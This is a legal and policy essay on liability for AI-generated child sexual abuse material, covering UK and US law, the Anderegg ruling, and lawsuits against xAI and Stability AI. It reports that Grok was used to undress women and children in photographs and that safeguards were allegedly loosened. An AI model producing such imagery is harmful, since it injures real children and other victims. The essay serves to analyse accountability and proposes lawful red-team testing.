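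She would therefore exempt anyone who possesses, shares or uses a model "without knowing or having reason to know" that it was trained on photographic CSAM. This clearly protects people who acquired a model before the Stanford study, but what "reason to know" would mean afterwards is less clear. Because the study received wide press coverage, a prosecutor might argue that any informed user of an early Stable Diffusion model should have suspected it was trained on such material. The user could reply that the study did not establish whether that particular model was trained on any of the abuse images.

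Requiring intent would avoid much of this dispute. Pfefferkorn's phrase "knowing and intentional misuse" suggests that the offender must also intend to use the tool for CSAM. Someone who uses a model to generate landscapes would then not be liable, even after reading about the Stanford study.

### The British offence

Britain defines the offence by the tool's purpose. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act contains matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

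The government wanted the law to close the same gap that Pfefferkorn had identified in the United States. According to the factsheet, making or possessing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in Britain, but models fine-tuned to produce it were not. The Internet Watch Foundation had found a web page linking to such models, which featured the likenesses of 128 named victims.

The British offence depends on what a tool was made or adapted for, not on its training data. It covers a model that someone adapted, using only lawful pictures, to produce abuse imagery, though Pfefferkorn would not call that model abuse-trained. A general-purpose model with a few abuse photographs in its training data is abuse-trained in her sense, but nobody made it to produce abuse imagery. British prosecutors need not reconstruct a dataset, but they must show what the tool was made or adapted for, which may be difficult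 with a model designed for explicit content in general. The Act does not say that producing abuse images must be the tool's main purpose.

The factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets people who optimise models for CSAM. The Act has no general exemption for developers, so their protection comes mainly from the requirement about purpose. The Act separately lets ministers permit organisations to possess these tools for appropriate purposes, such as testing what models can do.

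American lawmakers could not simply copy this approach. British law already bans any indecent image of a child that "appears to be a photograph", even if no child was involved, and the US Supreme Court struck down similar wording in 2002. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) writes that the constitutional rules behind *Anderegg* have no real counterpart in the United Kingdom. A US ban on every tool made for such images would cover tools that make some images the First Amendment protects. Pfefferkorn's focus on models trained on abuse imagery is narrower, but it gives Congress an argument based on harm to real children.

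The two approaches also differ on who must prove knowledge. A British defendant accused of possessing or supplying a tool has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Pfefferkorn notes that the US Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition* doubted whether the government could make defendants prove that their speech was lawful. An American law that put this burden on the accused might face the same objection.

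The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but most of it takes effect only on dates set by ministers. The law firm DWF reported in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. In late August the official text of the Act still marked the image-generator offences as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, throughout the United Kingdom. The Home Office's October police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), covers separate offences for "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images.

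## Who answers for misuse: users, developers and hosts

Under current US law, criminal responsibility for AI-generated CSAM falls mainly on the people who make or share the images. Pfefferkorn's 2024 paper is largely about how prosecutors should decide which of them to prosecute. She has said less about the companies that build image models and the sites that host them, though she discusses both more in her later work. Victims have begun to sue the developers.

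### Charging users for photographs

Pfefferkorn expects prosecutors to avoid many of the new legal questions by charging photographic CSAM where they find it. People who collect generated images may well have photographs too, and collections are often very large. In an Alabama case she cites, a man had more than 100,000 computer-generated images, but the government charged him with one count of possessing photographic CSAM. With that charge, prosecutors don't have to prove what data a model was trained on or answer a First Amendment defence. They also spend limited money on cases where someone certainly harmed a real child.

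A defendant can challenge the search that turned up the photographs if the only reason for it was a lawful generated image. Pfefferkorn thinks lawful images alone might not give police probable cause, but she expects judges to be reluctant to refuse a warrant, especially when the image looks real. She leaves open whether that would be good for society.

Prosecutors will often need obscenity law when a defendant has only AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn worries that the *Miller* test for obscenity lets local jurors decide what offends community standards. Courts and juries treated same-sex material as obscene well into the 1990s, and she fears that in a close case a jury might convict because the image shows gay or transgender people. She writes that a conviction on that basis "is not a win for society".

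How much this matters depends on how many cases are close. One federal appeals court has described the non-obscene material that section 1466A covers as a "very narrow" category, mainly older-looking teenagers in consensual and inoffensive acts. Jurors' prejudices are unlikely to decide a case about images of young children. Pfefferkorn predicts that prosecutors using obscenity law may favour cases about young children, which would keep many of the close ones out of court.

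### Images made and kept at home

*Stanley v. Georgia* established a limited right to keep obscene material at home. Pfefferkorn noted in 2024 that this right does not cover obscene images downloaded from the internet, and she thought the government could also ban possession of those generated on a company's servers. That left images a person generates on their own computer. Section 1466A reaches even these if the equipment once crossed a state or national border, as nearly all computers have. Pfefferkorn objected that this link to commerce must have some limit, or it would eliminate the right.

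This issue arose in *Anderegg*, which began in October 2023 when Meta reported images sent to a minor on Instagram and investigators traced the account to Anderegg. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) wrote the opinion upholding that dismissal. The government had argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's laptop had moved in interstate commerce and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly moved in commerce too. The government also asked them to limit *Stanley* to obscene material about adults, but they read it as a decision about the home, regardless of what the films showed.

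The government's remaining arguments were about protecting children, and the Supreme Court had already rejected each of them in *Free Speech Coalition* (2002). According to the opinion on Law.co, that decision left room for proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. The government offered none, and the judges found the research inconclusive when they reviewed it themselves. A later case with better evidence could be decided differently, even under the existing precedents.

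The ruling gives home users only limited protection. Anyone who generates an image also produces it, and the production charge against Anderegg is still pending. The appeal did not settle whether *Stanley* limits that charge. If *Stanley* does not, the government can punish someone for generating an image at home even when it cannot punish them for possessing it there.

Judge Lee also wrote a separate opinion, which Judge Kolar joined, noting that a major training dataset had contained CSAM. Lee suggested that demand for generated images might therefore affect demand for the real ones that models can train on. This is close to Pfefferkorn's argument about a market for training data. If the government could prove that link, it would have the same reason for banning possession at home that the Supreme Court accepted for photographs in *Osborne*. The record in *Anderegg* contained too little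 evidence to decide the question. In November, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, cited the ruling as showing that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

Pfefferkorn also doubts that a free society could enforce a ban on purely private generation. Police learned of Anderegg because he allegedly sent images through a service that reports such material. If he had shown them to nobody, he might never have been caught.

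### Section 230 and the companies

Pfefferkorn's 2024 paper expressly excludes safety measures for model makers and refers readers to the 2023 report by Thiel and his co-authors. It also does not examine civil remedies, so it is not an argument that developers owe victims nothing.

Pfefferkorn spoke about companies more directly in January 2026, after users of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, she pointed out that Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, gives no immunity from federal criminal law, including the child pornography statutes, which it names specifically. Some people had assumed that Section 230 would protect xAI.

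Pfefferkorn was talking about companies that generate the images themselves, such as xAI, which runs Grok on its own servers and can see what people ask for. She did not say that a developer who publishes a model's weights, and never sees what others make with them, runs the same risk.

Although a company like xAI lacks immunity, a prosecutor must still prove the elements of a crime, including knowledge. Pfefferkorn said the government has not, at least publicly, done much to enforce the CSAM laws against companies. She thought enforcement had become even less likely because the Trump administration had moved child-exploitation investigators and prosecutors to immigration work.

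The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. From May 2026 it also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's report. Pfefferkorn hoped this would ease victims' fear that the pictures will follow them for life. She also expected people to abuse the process to remove lawful material, and wanted platforms to publish figures on the requests they receive. The Act covers only images, so a victim can't use it to have the model that generated them taken down.

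### Permission to test

Her main proposal for developers is a safe harbor for red teaming. The obvious way to test whether a model can produce CSAM is to ask it to, but the tester would be requesting child pornography and, if the request worked, possessing it. In research published in 2025, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found that this risk frightened both companies and their employees, who feared going to prison for doing their jobs. She told Hendrix that the law should provide a "legal pathway" for such testing, and made the same case that month in an essay for the New York Times.

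Testing matters partly because a model may produce explicit material that nobody asked for. Developers can test with lawful substitutes, but the results may show that a model combines concepts in general without showing how it handles the illegal combination.

A company may not want to test, because customers want explicit content and a bad result could delay a release or become evidence in a lawsuit. A safe harbor would not force it to test, but it would remove a good excuse. At present, a developer can truthfully say that its lawyers forbade the test. If testing were lawful, a court hearing a negligence claim could reasonably ask why the developer had not done it. Compelling companies that still refused would require a legal duty to test, which goes further than Pfefferkorn's proposal.

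The objection about fine-tuning is harder to answer, because a model can pass every test before release and still be retrained to produce abuse images. Red teaming an open-weight model can show only how it behaves as published and, if testers try altering it, how easily others could change that behavior. This makes testing useful as one precaution among several, but developers should not be able to treat a pass as proof that a model is safe to publish.

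Britain has partly adopted the idea through the ministerial permissions in its 2026 Act. In the United States, Pfefferkorn was still asking for a legal pathway in January 2026.

### The case for suing developers

The lawsuits of 2026 go well beyond what Pfefferkorn has proposed. Three Tennessee teenagers began the class action against xAI in March, and two more plaintiffs joined when it expanded in July to include Stability AI. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the plaintiffs accuse the companies of negligence, defective product design, producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking and creating a public nuisance. They want damages and better safeguards. Lieff Cabraser, the law firm representing them, also relies on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets people sue over certain sex crimes committed against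 them as children.

The claims against xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July, depend heavily on what the company could see. One plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her, taken when she was about eleven. She alleges that xAI sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children only one report about her, which left out the generated images and the stepfather's IP address, and that the company then failed to answer investigators' requests.

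xAI has also gone after a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating CSAM with Grok. That suit does not answer the ones against xAI, because a user and a company can both be liable for the same image. An earlier class action, which Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes, blames the company for failing to install safeguards. The plaintiffs in an August suit make a further allegation, reported in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, that xAI feeds Grok's abusive images back into its training.

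Stability AI's position is different because it generally cannot see what people do with its open-weight models. The three Tennessee plaintiffs say the man who made CSAM from their photographs used a phone app that relied on Stability AI's tools. Their best argument is that the company had shown it could build a safer model. Stability AI said in 2022 that it had filtered explicit content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Users complained, and the plaintiffs allege that the company then loosened its safeguards to win them back. In the complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, they say such models "would foreseeably be used to generate CSAM" without safeguards in the model itself. Stability AI told NPR that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

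The general case for this claim is strong. The developer of an open-weight model has one good chance to limit misuse, before release. The user may be impossible to find or too poor to compensate a victim, and the government pursues only a tiny share of the reports it gets. If only users answer for the harm, the developer gains from a popular, permissive model and pays for none of the damage.

The plaintiffs' difficulty is proving causation. Researchers cited by NPR found that Stable Diffusion 2 was much less popular than the versions before and after it. This helps the plaintiffs show a motive for loosening the safeguards, but it also suggests that many users would have kept the older versions. The plaintiffs may also have to show which version the app used. Pfefferkorn says that "nudify" apps usually run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Stability AI says another company released. These problems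 don't defeat the claim, since a safer model might still have stopped some people, but the argument is strongest for the first release and weakens with each later one.

### What hosts must do

The duty to report apparent CSAM does not cover images that violate only the obscenity statute, but Pfefferkorn expects online services to report nearly everything. A service that fails to report a real photograph risks prosecution and large fines, while one that reports a lawful image risks almost nothing. Platforms already report cartoons, and sometimes pictures that parents have sent to a doctor. She raised the possibility of a safe harbor for platforms that don't report an image because they believe in good faith that it is wholly virtual, but she doubted Congress would loosen platforms' duties.

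These rules are not well suited to sites that host models. They cover any sample images on the site, but if Pfefferkorn is right that federal CSAM law does not apply to the models themselves, a site has no duty to report a model file, even one trained on photographs of abuse. In 2024 she noted that some services with weak safeguards were becoming more aware of their potential liability and tightening their own rules.

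After finding the links in LAION-5B, Thiel urged that models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 be withdrawn unless they had safety measures, and that hosting sites stop distributing them where feasible. He also suggested retraining models to remove particular concepts. Neither remedy affects copies that people have already downloaded. Pfefferkorn's remark about nudify apps, made two years later, suggests that version 1.5 was still widely used.

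Thiel preferred transparency to strict rules on distribution. This preference fits his experience with LAION-5B, because rules that punish open release could lead developers to hide their training data from researchers like him.

Thiel and Pfefferkorn disagree less than their proposals suggest. Thiel considers which models are dangerous enough to withdraw, and a host can withdraw a model even if nobody has done wrong. Because Pfefferkorn is considering whom the state may punish, she needs proof of what a person knew. The possible offence she discusses for models trained on abuse imagery would cover a host that knowingly misused such a model, but not one that merely kept an unsafe model available. Thiel's recommendation covers that second host too, but only as good practice.

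### One model from developer to user

If a company trains a general-purpose image model on pictures from the web and its staff unknowingly download abuse photographs, they have not committed the federal possession offence, which requires knowledge. They may have committed it if they discover the photographs and keep them. Publishing the model's weights is a separate act, and on Pfefferkorn's reading federal CSAM law does not cover it. A victim suing the company for negligence would have to show, roughly, that this kind of misuse was foreseeable and that the company failed to take reasonable precautions that would have prevented the harm, but would not need to prove that it knew about any particular user. A claim under Masha's Law is more demanding, because it depends on a violation of one of the criminal statutes the law lists.

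A person who fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model on photographs of child sexual abuse knowingly possesses those photographs, which is a serious crime whatever happens to the model. Sharing the altered model may not be a CSAM offence in itself. A prosecutor could try to charge the person with aiding the crimes of those who use it, but would have to prove that the person intended to help them.

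A site that hosts the altered model must report any abuse images its staff find on the model's page, and Section 230 will not protect the site from federal prosecution if it knowingly keeps them online. If the page offers only the model file, the site is probably not breaking federal CSAM law, even if its staff know how the model was made. They would face much greater legal risk if they promoted the model for making abuse images.

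Section 2252A applies if a user downloads an open-weight model, makes an image of an identifiable child at home and knowingly sends it to someone. If the image shows no real child but is obscene, sending it is still a crime. Keeping such an image at home is protected in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin under *Anderegg*, although the user could still be charged with producing it. Pfefferkorn believes the user would lose this protection if the model was trained on abuse photographs. A prosecutor making that argument would have to prove what the model was trained on, and probably also that the user knew.
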